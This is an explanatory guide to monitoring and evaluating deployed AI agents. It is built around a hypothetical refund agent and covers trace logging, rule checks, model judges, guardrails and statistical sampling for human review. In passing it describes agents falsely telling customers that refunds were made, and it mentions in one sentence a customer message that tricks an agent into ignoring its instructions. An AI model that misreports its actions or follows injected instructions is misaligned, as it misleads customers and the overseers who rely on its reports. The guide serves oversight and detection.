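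Test cases also become outdated. If the shop extends its return window to 60 days, the test will mark a correct refund for the 45-day-old kettle as a failure. A developer who trusts the test might change the agent to refuse refunds that customers are owed. Standards can also rise. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues began to demand better work as agents improved during the project.

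Once an agent passes every task, the test can still detect a decline but can't show whether a new version is better. hamel.dev recommends making such tests harder, running them less often or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones. A check of the payment ledger costs almost nothing, so the shop can keep it. After changing the tasks, the team can't compare the new score directly with the old one, but it can run both versions of the agent on the new set.

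A test also becomes less informative if developers adjust the agent's instructions until it passes all 100 tasks, because they may have fixed those tasks and little else. The company can keep 25 tasks hidden from the developers and run them only when deciding whether to release the agent. If the agent passes 98% of attempts at the tasks the developers worked with and 88% of attempts at the hidden ones, 88% is the better guide to how it will perform with real customers.

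## Checking live runs automatically

Once the refund agent is live, software can check all 500 of its daily runs if the traces contain the necessary evidence. Fixed rules are the cheapest checks. Complaints and other signals from customers and staff cost only a little more but arrive late. Model judges can assess criteria that depend on meaning, but cost the most and make mistakes.

### What to record and what to leave out

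A company can test its traces by asking whether a reviewer could reconstruct one decision from them without relying on the agent's explanation. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose this test in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents. They list ten kinds of record that a review needs, and no study they examined kept all ten. Studies most often recorded the agent's reasoning and confidence, which are the weakest evidence. Records from outside the agent, such as a broker's statement, were among the least common.

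For the refund agent, a useful trace contains:

- Every tool call and result, with the time. If someone corrects a delivery date next week, a reviewer will still need the date that the agent saw.
- The versions of the model, instructions and policy text, which may differ from the ones the company tested.
- Anything the agent stored for later runs, and which runs used it.
- The name of anyone who approved, changed or rejected an action.
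- The payment system's own entry for the refund, linked to the run by its reference number.

The payment entry should come from a ledger that the agent can't edit. In a fictional example by Ren and colleagues, a trading agent's records show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Nobody could find that error by reading the agent's records alone.

Full traces also contain personal data. A photo of a cracked kettle may show the address label on the box, and customers sometimes type card numbers into a chat. If the company isn't allowed to store something, software has to remove it before saving the trace. According to hamel.dev, redaction tools miss sensitive details, so someone should check their output, and the edits must preserve the behavior under review. If software replaces every customer's name with the same placeholder, a reviewer can't see that the agent opened the wrong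 person's order. Using a consistent code for each customer avoids this.

When the evaluation team isn't allowed to see some traces, hamel.dev suggests working with experts who already have permission, and using invented traces only as a last resort. The company must also decide when to delete traces. Deleting them early protects customers, but a complaint may arrive two months after the refund, and the AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

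### Rule-based checks

Three rules cover much of the refund agent's work. One checks for the mandatory policy lookup. Software searches the trace for a call to fetch the policy, then confirms that the call succeeded, returned text, and came before the payment.

Another rule compares what the agent claims to have done with what it did. If the agent tells the customer that a refund is on its way, the ledger should contain a payment for that order. It is better to make the agent end each run by choosing a status from a fixed list, such as "refunded", "refused" or "handed over", which software can compare with the ledger. Searching replies for phrases such as "I've refunded" will miss other wordings. This check would find the false successes that Advani counted.

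A third rule recalculates the payment. It counts the days since delivery, compares the amount with the price, and confirms that the money goes to the original card. For amounts above $50, it also checks that the customer attached a photo, though it can't verify that the photo shows a crack.

Rules like these need little testing. hamel.dev recommends at least one example that should pass and one that should fail for every condition, plus important edge cases, such as an order delivered exactly 30 days ago.

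A rule can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic verdicts with those of experts on more than 1,300 runs by web-browsing agents. The rule-based evaluations rejected many runs that the experts accepted, which made some agents look worse than they were. A company can reduce this problem by writing rules only for conditions that a run must meet whatever route the agent takes.

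Some rules can block an action, while others can only score it afterwards. hamel.dev calls the blocking kind guardrails. Guardrails should usually run within a few milliseconds and cover clear, serious failures. The team should treat each false alarm as a product fault, because it affects a customer. The 30-day limit and the original-card rule are good candidates. The payment system could also block payment until the trace contains the policy lookup. Checks on the wording of a reply can run overnight. The payment system holds refunds between $100 and $500 until the evening, so a slower check can still catch a bad one in time to cancel it.

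### Complaints, reversals and repeat contacts

Customers and staff react to the agent's mistakes in ways that the company already records. A complaint may reveal a refusal that broke the policy or a refund that was too small. Sometimes a support worker reverses the agent's decision by cancelling a held refund or paying one that the agent refused. A reversal is stronger evidence of a mistake than a complaint because an employee looked at the case and changed the outcome. If a customer writes again about the same order within a week, the first reply may not have solved the problem.

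These signals miss failures that benefit the customer. If 15 of the refund agent's 25 daily failures are overpayments, complaints can reveal ten at most. The signals also produce false alarms, since a second message may be a thank-you and an angry customer may have received the correct decision.

Ratings can also make a product look worse than it is. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes an AI app generator whose users clicked "dislike" when an app crashed but often didn't click "like" when it worked, so the ratio of dislikes to likes exaggerated the product's problems. Complaints and ratings are useful for finding bad runs, but a company can't calculate an agent's failure rate from them.

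### Building a model judge

Three of the refund agent's six criteria depend at least partly on meaning, so a model judge should check them. They are whether the customer was owed the refund (does the photo show damage?), whether a refusal was justified, and whether everything in the reply was true.

Each criterion should have its own judge. According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake is to ask one judge to find too many kinds of error. The judge for false statements would check only whether every statement in the reply about the order, the policy or the payment matches the records. It would get the reply, the tool results, the policy text and a few labeled examples, and return a short reason followed by pass or fail.

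A judge needs evidence from the whole run, but more input doesn't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones. Judges that saw 48 screenshots from across the run were 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than those that saw only the last one. But with the total amount of image data held constant, 192 tiny screenshots gave worse results than 12 or 48 larger ones. hamel.dev recommends removing one piece of input at a time and checking whether the judge still agrees with people.

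The company then needs runs that a trusted expert has marked as pass or fail, about 100 to 200 for each criterion. With 200 runs, it could use 30 as examples in the judge's instructions, 85 to find and fix disagreements between the judge and the expert, and the last 85 to test the finished judge. If the team changes the judge after seeing the test results, it needs new test runs, because the old ones have influenced the design.

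Both the 85 runs used for fixing disagreements and the 85 held back should contain at least 30 failures and 30 acceptable runs. A random sample won't contain that many failures, so the team has to search for them. It can also create some, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does by damaging a correct trace in a known way, for example by inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist. Created failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the team shouldn't use them as a replacement for real failures.

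Even a careful test leaves the judge's catch rate uncertain. If the judge catches 35 of 50 held-back failures, its measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

### One day of the refund judge's verdicts

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and a company should measure them separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failed runs that it marks as failures. Some guides, including hamel.dev, treat a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two terms, so a company should check which convention its software uses.

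Suppose the refund agent's three judges work together, and a run fails if any of them fails it. Their false alarms add up. If each judge wrongly fails 3.5% of acceptable runs, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly fail about 10%. Their combined sensitivity is then 0.9. Suppose their combined specificity is 0.7. On an average day, 475 of the agent's 500 runs are acceptable and 25 are failures:

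| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable runs | 427.5 | 47.5 | 475 |
| Failed runs | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| Total | 435 | 65 | 500 |

On average, the judge flags 65 runs, of which 17.5 are real failures, and misses another 7.5 failures. A person who reads the flagged runs will find that nearly three-quarters of them are fine. Counting the flagged runs as failures also gives a failure rate of 13%, when the true rate is 5%. The company can correct this estimate if it knows the judge's error rates, but it still won't know which verdicts were wrong.

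The judge gives the right verdict on 445 of the 500 runs, or 89%. That is lower than the 95% that software would score by passing every run without reading it, even though such software would catch no failed runs.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the agent improves. If it failed in only 1% of its runs, the same judge would flag 53 runs a day, of which 3.5 would be real failures. The reviewer would read about 15 flagged runs to find each one.

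A judge should rarely block actions. On these figures, this one would delay nearly 48 acceptable runs a day to stop about 18 failures. According to hamel.dev, teams should almost never put a slow model judge between the agent and the customer, though one may be feasible for a minority of borderline cases. Blocking makes more sense when a single failure would do serious damage, as with the dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic screen looks for.

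### How closely judges agree with people

Several studies compared how model judges and people assessed agents' runs. *CXBench* (2026) covers customer service in regulated businesses, and *CI-Work* (2026) covers how workplace agents use sensitive information. *iPrefBench* (2026) and *iOSWorld* (2026) test agents that operate phones, as Wang and colleagues did.

| Study | Human-labeled material | How the judge compared |
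|---|---|---|
| *CXBench* | 120 runs | Same verdict on 88% |
| *CI-Work* | About 360 cases | Same verdict as the majority of three people in 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 runs | Same verdict on 76% to 91%, depending on the method and model |
| *iPrefBench* | 100 runs | Same verdict on 97% |
| *iOSWorld* | 128 runs | 148 disagreements over single criteria, 79 too lenient and 69 too strict |

People don't always agree either. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators gave the same verdict 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements. A judge that matches the final verdict on 90% of runs therefore does about as well as a company could expect on similar tasks.

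In *CXBench*, the judge passed 23 of the 27 runs that an expert had accepted (85% specificity) and failed 83 of the 93 that the expert had rejected (89% sensitivity). When it failed a run, it was right 95% of the time, partly because more than three-quarters of the runs in the sample were failures. With the same error rates, the judge would flag about 93 of the refund agent's 500 daily runs, and only 24% of those would be real failures. The judge could also perform worse on new runs, because the researchers had used the same 120 runs to refine it.

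*AgentLTL* (2026) gives an even clearer example of misleading agreement. It used a model judge and a rule-based check to assess whether each of 1,917 traces supported the agent's answer. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, barely above chance. The judge accepted 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75% even if their verdicts were unrelated. The paper concludes that the judge applied all of the rule's requirements and more. But its published figures imply that the rule rejected about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted.

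Higher agreement is possible when the judge has specific points to check. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge compared each run with a list of subgoals, and kappa was between 0.84 and 0.92. But the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises kappa.

### What judges overlook

A judge can detect a failure without the company finding out. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using generated conversations with five to nine customer messages each. In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate that passed or failed each conversation flagged none of them.

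In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing responses and a few fixed rules. A company can check for this kind of fault by planting a run that the judge should fail and seeing whether the verdict reaches a person.

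Zhang and colleagues also found that the judge was worse at catching failures that involved several messages. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. Assessing the agent's response requires comparing the allergy with the contents of the cart. With the refund agent, a customer might accept a replacement kettle in the first message and ask for a refund in the fifth. A judge given only the last reply can't detect that the agent gave the customer both.

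*BabelJudge* lists other known biases. When judges compare two traces, they may favor one because of its position or because it is longer. They may also miss invented tool calls and wrong values in real ones. A judge that passes or fails one run at a time can't favor one trace over another, but it could still miss an $800 refund on an $80 kettle, so rules should check amounts even when a judge reads the same trace.

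Some judges err consistently in one direction. In *CI-Work*, the judge disagreed with people in 43 cases, and in 38 of them it missed the agent's use of sensitive information. Among runs that nearly every judging method got wrong, Wang and colleagues found that one underlying model rejected too many successes, while another accepted too many failures. If a company replaces the model behind its judge, the measured failure rate can therefore change even though the agent hasn't. The company should run the new judge on the human-labeled runs before comparing the results.

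A judge may also make the same errors as the agent. If the agent refuses a refund because the policy text is out of date, a judge that reads the same text will approve the refusal, even if the judge comes from another vendor. The company can prevent this only by checking the policy text and order data against another source.

Using the same model for the agent and the judge is usually acceptable, according to hamel.dev, as long as the judge agrees with people on held-back runs. In *iOSWorld*, a judge from another model family agreed with people only slightly better than one from the agent's own family, though that comparison covered just 32 runs. Adding a second judge doesn't ensure correct verdicts, because two judges can agree and both be wrong.

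Judges are also better at detecting that a run failed than at finding where it went wrong. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to name and locate the errors in 148 long traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The best model scored 11%. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests whether methods can find the one step that caused a failure. Its best method succeeded in 34% of cases on average, with 53% on customer-service tasks and 24% on programming tasks that averaged about 120 steps. A company can let a judge pick out suspicious runs, but people should still work out the causes.

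Some work is hard to judge because even experts struggle to agree on what is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

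The researchers needed a lot of help to agree with one another. Baig and colleagues estimate that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the study kept only the preferences they felt strongly about. Limiting the comparisons to pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. An agent that recommends which projects a company should fund would be similarly hard to judge. An automated judge could check that the budget adds up, but people should assess the recommendation.

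### An app generator that combines several signals

Kryzhanouski works at Rork, whose AI generates thousands of mobile apps a day from users' descriptions. Rork tried several measures separately before combining them. Engineers' opinions of which model "felt better" varied too much. Error counts were hard to interpret because one type of error would fall 4% while another rose 4%. Reversals, in which a user discards a new version of an app and returns to the old one, identified clear failures, but some users tolerated poor apps and others discarded good ones over small flaws.

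The combined system records reversals, along with the model that built the app and the complexity of the request. It also counts technical errors. Five types made up 94% of these errors, so the team could change the AI's instructions to prevent them. For major decisions, the system tests whether generated apps work. A photography app, for example, must take a picture, offer at least three filters and save the edited photo. A full test runs 30 checks on each of 30 requests, or 900 checks in total, so Rork doesn't run it continuously.

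For the fourth signal, a language model scores every message a user sends, from −10 (completely stuck) to +10 (preparing to publish an app). "Nothing works anymore" scores −10, and "Add a settings screen" scores +6. When a score falls below −4, Rork's support staff contact the user. Kryzhanouski reports that these scores correlated at 0.67 with whether users were still active after 30 days, compared with 0.34 for satisfaction surveys and 0.41 for how often people used the product.

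He doesn't give the number of users or explain the calculation. The model is also instructed to consider how likely each user is to stay, so it is unsurprising that its scores predict who does. The scores don't measure how many apps worked. The same method would be even less informative for refunds, because a customer who is refunded $80 by mistake will probably sound pleased.

Rork's experience is a useful guide to dividing the work. Reversals and messages point to unhappy users, error counts help engineers find the cause, and the expensive tests show whether the apps work. Kryzhanouski recommends assigning dedicated evaluation staff once a system produces more than 1,000 outputs a day, and spending 15–20% of AI development resources on evaluation.

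### The cost of judging every run

Vendors charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, reported that the model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The simplest judge that Wang and colleagues tested used about 3,500 tokens per run. If each of the refund agent's judges reads that much and writes 200 tokens, one verdict costs 4.5 cents, and using three judges on all 500 daily runs costs $67.50 a day.

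A more elaborate judge may cost more without being more accurate. One method that Wang and colleagues tested used 21,900 tokens per run and was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the simple judge using the same model. At that many tokens per run, the refund agent's daily bill would be $343.50. hamel.dev suggests developing a judge with a powerful model, then trying cheaper ones and measuring how much accuracy they lose.

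At $3 for each six-minute review, having people read the 65 flagged runs costs $195 a day, nearly three times as much as the judges. Using rules first can reduce both costs. Software checks all 500 runs, and the judges then assess only those that depend on meaning: the 100 that end without a refund and the 120 with refunds above $50, which require a photo. For the other 280 runs, rules can check everything except the wording of the reply.

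Suppose five of the day's 25 failures are among the small refunds and 20 are among the other runs. The rules catch three of the five and ten of the 20, with no false alarms. That leaves 210 runs for the judges, including ten failures.

| | Judges on every run | Rules first, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| Runs judged | 500 | 210 |
| Runs flagged | 65 | 40 |
| Real failures among them | 17.5 | 20 |
| Failures missed | 7.5 | 5 |
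| Cost of the judges | $67.50 | $28.35 |
| Cost of reading flagged runs | $195 | $120 |
| Total cost per day | $262.50 | $148.35 |

Using rules first finds more failures and costs a little over half as much, mainly because it produces 20 false alarms instead of 47.5. The result depends on how many failures the rules can catch. The failures left for the judges may be harder than average, but even if the judges caught only half of them, the company would still find 18.

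The company could save more by running the judges on a random sample each night. A sample can be enough to follow the agent's overall performance, but it would miss most individual failures. If all 40 agents had results like those in the right-hand column, the company would have 1,600 flagged runs a day, which would take 160 hours to read.

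## Choosing which runs people should read

If all 40 of the company's agents produced as many flagged runs as the refund agent, people would need 160 hours a day to read them. People also need to read some of the runs that passed, because the automatic checks may have missed failures in them. The company therefore has to choose which runs people read, and the right selection depends on what it wants to learn.

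To measure how often an agent fails, the company should pick runs at random, so that the runs people read are representative of all runs. To find failures that the team can fix, it should pick the runs that look most suspicious. A manager who reads 50 runs that led to complaints and finds 30 failures has 30 useful examples, but still doesn't know how often the agent fails overall.

### How precise a random sample is

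In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of being chosen. Software should pick the runs, because people introduce patterns without meaning to. If a reviewer skips a 40-minute trace and takes the next one instead, the sample will contain too few long runs, which may be the ones that fail most.

Even a proper random sample can contain more or fewer failures than usual. If the true failure rate is *p* and a reviewer reads *n* runs, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate, so the margin of error is:

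*m* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The refund agent fails in 5% of its runs. With 200 reviews, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 3 percentage points either way. A sample this size contains ten failures on average, but six or fourteen would not be unusual.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

A margin of 1 point requires about 1,825 reviews, or 182 hours of reading. Cutting the margin to a third takes nine times as many reviews. At 200 reviews a month, the company would need nine months to complete them, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

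The total number of runs hardly affects the precision of an estimate as long as people read only a small part of them. A sample of 200 is about as informative for the refund agent's 15,000 monthly runs as it would be for 1.5 million. The company should therefore set a number of reviews for each agent instead of a percentage. At 10%, people would review 1,500 of the refund agent's runs a month, with a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, but only 15 runs of an agent that works five times a day, which is too few for a useful estimate.

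The formula is an approximation and is less accurate when there are few failures. For ten failures in 200 runs, it gives a range of 2% to 8%, while the more accurate Wilson interval gives 2.7% to 9.0%. Neither range accounts for reviewers' mistakes. If the true failure rate is 5% and reviewers miss 40% of failures, they will measure a rate of about 3%, and reading more runs will only narrow the range around that wrong figure.

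### Rare failures and samples that contain none

A sample that measures the overall failure rate well enough can still miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* random reviews include at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong customer once in every 1,000 runs, or about every two days. A reviewer who reads 200 runs has an 18% chance of seeing it. The reviewer would have to read about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

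| Random reviews | Hours at six minutes each | Margin at a 5% failure rate | Chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.3 points | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 3.0 points | 18% |
| 500 | 50 | 1.9 points | 39% |
| 1,825 | 182 | 1.0 point | 84% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.8 points | 95% |

When a sample contains no failures, the margin formula gives a failure rate of 0% with a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which says that if *n* random runs contain no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. The rule works because the chance of *n* acceptable runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate, and this drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 200 reviews without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 225 failures a month.

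Social media companies have the same problem when they estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that when a type of violation is too rare in the company's samples to estimate a rate, Meta publishes only an upper limit. A company that deploys agents can likewise report a failure rate "below 1.5%" instead of "no failures".

### Picking runs that look suspicious

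Reading runs at random is a slow way to find faults, because 19 out of 20 of the refund agent's runs are fine. A targeted sample focuses on runs that are more likely to be faulty or whose faults would cost more.

The simplest method is to select by risk, for example by reading the runs with the largest refunds that nobody had to approve. This finds expensive failures but reveals little about small ones. The company can also read the runs that a model judge marked as failures. According to hamel.dev, this favors problems the judge can already detect. A third option is to read the runs on which the judge was least confident. These often reveal where the criteria are vague, such as on whether a faint scratch counts as damage, but they leave out runs on which the judge was confident and wrong.

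Complaints lead reviewers to failures that bothered a customer, but many failures produce no complaint. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that at the image-sharing site Pinterest, the share of views going to rule-breaking posts correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports.

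Novelty is the best of these signals for finding failures nobody has thought of. The monitoring vendor Arize recommends reading requests unlike any the team has categorized. For the refund agent, this might be the first request about a gift someone else paid for. Arize also suggests looking at runs that finished suspiciously fast, since a lookup that returns nothing takes very little time.

Software can detect some warning signs without a language model. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, wrote rules to detect customers who rephrase a request or ask for a human, and agents that repeat a tool call or get an empty result. They applied the rules to recorded runs from τ-bench, the simulated airline and retail tasks. Three annotators then read 300 runs, without knowing how each had been chosen, and judged whether each gave a developer enough evidence to form an idea for improving the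 agent.

The annotators found 82% of the runs chosen by these rules useful, compared with 54% of random ones. A simpler method, picking conversations with at least ten customer messages, reached 74%, and its difference from the rules could be chance. A company could therefore start with long conversations and add better signals later. The rules had a clearer advantage over random selection among runs the benchmark had counted as successes, where 67% of their picks were useful, compared with 41% of random ones. Some of these runs reached the right result but broke a policy or used tools inefficiently.

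The experiment used simulated customers, who may show frustration differently from real ones. The rules also can't detect a fluent, unremarkable run that is wrong, such as one in which the agent politely refunds the 45-day-old kettle. Chen and colleagues recommend combining the rules with checks of the outcome.

The results also show why a company can't use a targeted sample to calculate a failure rate. All three methods drew from the same pool of runs, but 37% of the random runs had failed, compared with 52% of those chosen by the rules and 70% of the long conversations. A reviewer who read only the long conversations would have thought the agents failed nearly twice as often as they did.

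The same would happen with the refund agent. About 27% of the runs that its judge flags are real failures, more than five times the agent's true failure rate. If the team improved the judge to raise fewer false alarms, this percentage would go up, and the agent would seem to be getting worse.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately

A company can use one set of reviews for both purposes if it records how it chose the runs. Stratified sampling means dividing the runs into groups, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting each group's results by the group's size.

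When model judges read all of the refund agent's runs, they flag 13%. Of these, 27% are real failures, compared with 1.7% of the other runs. Suppose reviewers read 100 runs from each group and find 27 failures among the flagged runs and two among the rest. The raw failure rate is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. The weighted rate is:

0.13 × 27% + 0.87 × 2% = 5.25%

A simple random sample of 200 would have contained only about ten failures. The stratified sample gives the team nearly three times as many examples to learn from, and its estimate is also more precise. Let *W* be a group's share of all runs, with *f* for flagged and *u* for unflagged. The margin is then:

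*m* = 1.96 × √(*W*f² × *p*f(1 − *p*f)/*n*f + *W*u² × *p*u(1 − *p*u)/*n*u)

For the refund agent, this comes to 2.5 points instead of 3.0. A simple random sample would need 294 reviews to do as well. The best split depends on whether the company cares more about precision or about finding failures:

| How the company chooses 200 runs | Failures found, on average | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 10 | 3.0 points |
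| 26 flagged, 174 unflagged | 10 | 2.8 points |
| 67 flagged, 133 unflagged | 20 | 2.4 points |
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 29 | 2.5 points |
| 180 flagged, 20 unflagged | 49 | 5.0 points |

The second row keeps the groups in their natural proportions, and the margin still shrinks a little. As *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) explains, fixing the number of runs from each group removes the part of the variation among runs that comes from differences between the groups. For the refund agent, that part is about 15% of the total. The 67/133 split shrinks the margin further because it puts more reviews where the verdicts vary most.

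The last row shows the danger of sampling too many flagged runs. With only 20 unflagged runs in the sample, each one represents more than 4% of the agent's work. Finding one failure among them instead of none would more than double the estimate.

Reviewers should get both groups in one shuffled queue, with the judge's verdict hidden. Otherwise they will expect failures in one batch and acceptable runs in the other. Mixing the groups evenly also raises the share of failures in the queue from 5% to about 14%. If the findings from experiments on rare targets also apply to traces, reviewers should then miss fewer of the failures they see.

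A good judge can reduce the number of human reviews much further than this one does. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives how many reviews are needed when a model scores every run and people read a random subset. If people would need to read *n* runs without the model, they still need to read at least *n*(1 − *R*²) with it, where *R* is the correlation between the model's scores and human verdicts. In one of Kim's examples, *R*² is 0.7 and the model scores 2,000 items, so 65 human reviews are as informative as 200 without the model.

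The refund judge's *R*² is only 0.15, so even if the judge scored all 15,000 monthly runs, the company would still need 170 human reviews instead of 200. A judge that gives the right verdict 89% of the time can save little human work when failures are rare. The company has to measure *R*² on its own runs, because if it used a figure from another product, it might review far too few.

Kim also recommends more human reviews for the kinds of work on which the model predicts people's verdicts poorly. This reduced the total number of reviews by 12.9% in the most favorable case, but by barely 2% when two kinds of work differed more moderately, so a design with many groups is seldom worth the trouble.

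Dobi and colleagues give each item, rather than each group, its own chance of selection, based on a risk score and the number of people who saw the item. They correct for the unequal chances by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. Suppose the refund agent's software had a 10% chance of selecting a $100 refund and a 0.5% chance of selecting a $5 refund. A bad $100 refund in the sample would represent ten runs, and a bad $5 refund would represent 200. The software has to save these probabilities when it selects the runs. Every run also needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out part of the agent's work.

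Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year. For the three types of violation that Dobi and colleagues report, samples chosen using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. In a simulation, a moderate emphasis on risky items narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%. An extreme emphasis made the range 2.9 times as wide as the moderate emphasis did, for the same reason that the 180/20 split does badly.

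### Sending doubtful runs to experts

Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send experts the runs on which the judge is least confident, and also check a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample can reveal failures that the judge passed with high confidence.

The random sample of items the model is confident about needs to be large enough to show whether they are accurate. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a language model to help label information from clinical trial documents. Human experts agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 items where it was least confident, and on all 24 items sampled at random from the rest. This suggests that low confidence pointed to harder cases. But by the rule of three, 24 correct items are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the sample was too small to prove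 that the confident labels were accurate.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured how many errors reviewers can catch by reading only the most doubtful 5% of answers. They had three small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The problems came from GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

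The researchers compared two ways of ranking the answers. The first used the judge's own score, the probability it assigned to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the answer was correct. The second used a probe, a small classifier applied to the judge's internal activity at the moment it output its verdict. They trained the probe on answers they already knew to be right or wrong.

| Model and problems | Error rate | Most errors a 5% review could catch | Caught with the judge's score | Caught with the probe |
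|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 82% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Random selection would catch 5% of the errors in every row, so both methods helped. The third column is 5% divided by the error rate, because people can't catch more errors than the number of answers they read. Nearly every answer the probe selected in the last row was wrong, so catching 10% of the errors isn't a poor result. There were too many errors to read within the budget.

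The probe caught more errors than the judge's score in all six cases, but few companies could use it. It requires thousands of labeled answers and access to the model's internal activity, which vendors of closed models generally don't provide. It also worked less well on new material. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other, the judge's score ranked the answers better than the probe did in five of six cases. The model settings also differed between the two sets, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. The study covered only mathematics, and its percentages may not apply to refunds or to today's largest models.

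A company that buys or builds a tool for selecting runs should judge it by the share of failures it catches within the number of runs its people can read, rather than by its overall accuracy. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the two rankings were about equally good overall, but the probe caught 9 percentage points more of the errors at a 5% review budget.

Gulati and Wunder also give a formula for the failure rate among the runs that nobody reads:

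unread failure rate = *p* × (1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the overall failure rate, *b* is the share of runs that people read, and *R* is the share of all failures that those runs contain. This *R* is not Kim's correlation. If reviewers read 5% of the refund agent's runs and caught 31% of the failures, 3.6% of the unread runs would be failures.

A company can also start from the failure rate it is willing to accept. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, treats human review as a budget that a firm sets to stay within a risk limit. It recommends testing the chosen review rate on data not used to choose it. Suppose the shop wants no more than 2% of unread refund runs to be failures. Reading all 65 flagged runs each day would meet this limit, since 1.7% of the rest are failures, but it would take 6.5 hours a day for one agent. To meet a 1% limit, the shop would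 need a judge that misses fewer failures. Reading more of the unflagged runs at random would find more failures, but the runs left unread would still fail 1.7% of the time on average.

### Whether software should score every run

Some vendors argue that sampling is a mistake. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, written for the software company Splunk, Lacey says that teams typically use a model judge on 10% of their agents' work or less because judging is expensive. Lacey argues that such a sample will almost never include the worst failures, because they are unusual. Examples include an agent stuck in a loop for ten minutes and a customer's message that tricks the agent into ignoring its instructions. Scoring everything would also reveal a faulty new version on the day of its release, and a fast enough scorer could block a bad action before it reached a customer.

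Splunk sells models called Luna-2 that score runs for roughly 97% less than the largest models, according to Lacey. Judging all of the refund agent's runs would then cost about $2 a day instead of $67.50, which would remove the usual reason for sampling. When Chen and colleagues called it cost-prohibitive to have a model judge every run, they were writing about ordinary prices. Lacey does not report how often Luna-2 agrees with people, and the savings may not be worth it if a cheaper judge misses more failures.

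The argument holds for isolated disasters, since a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a single disastrous run in a month. It is much weaker for faults that recur. The agent that pays the wrong customer once in 1,000 runs does so about 15 times a month, and a 10% sample has a 79% chance of including at least one of those runs. The judge might still not recognize the error.

Scoring every run doesn't reveal the scorer's errors. The refund judge can score all 15,000 runs in a month and still pass about 225 failed runs. It would also report a failure rate of 13% when the true rate is 5%, even with no sampling error. A person who read 200 random runs would typically estimate a rate between 2% and 8%, which is less precise but much closer to the true rate.

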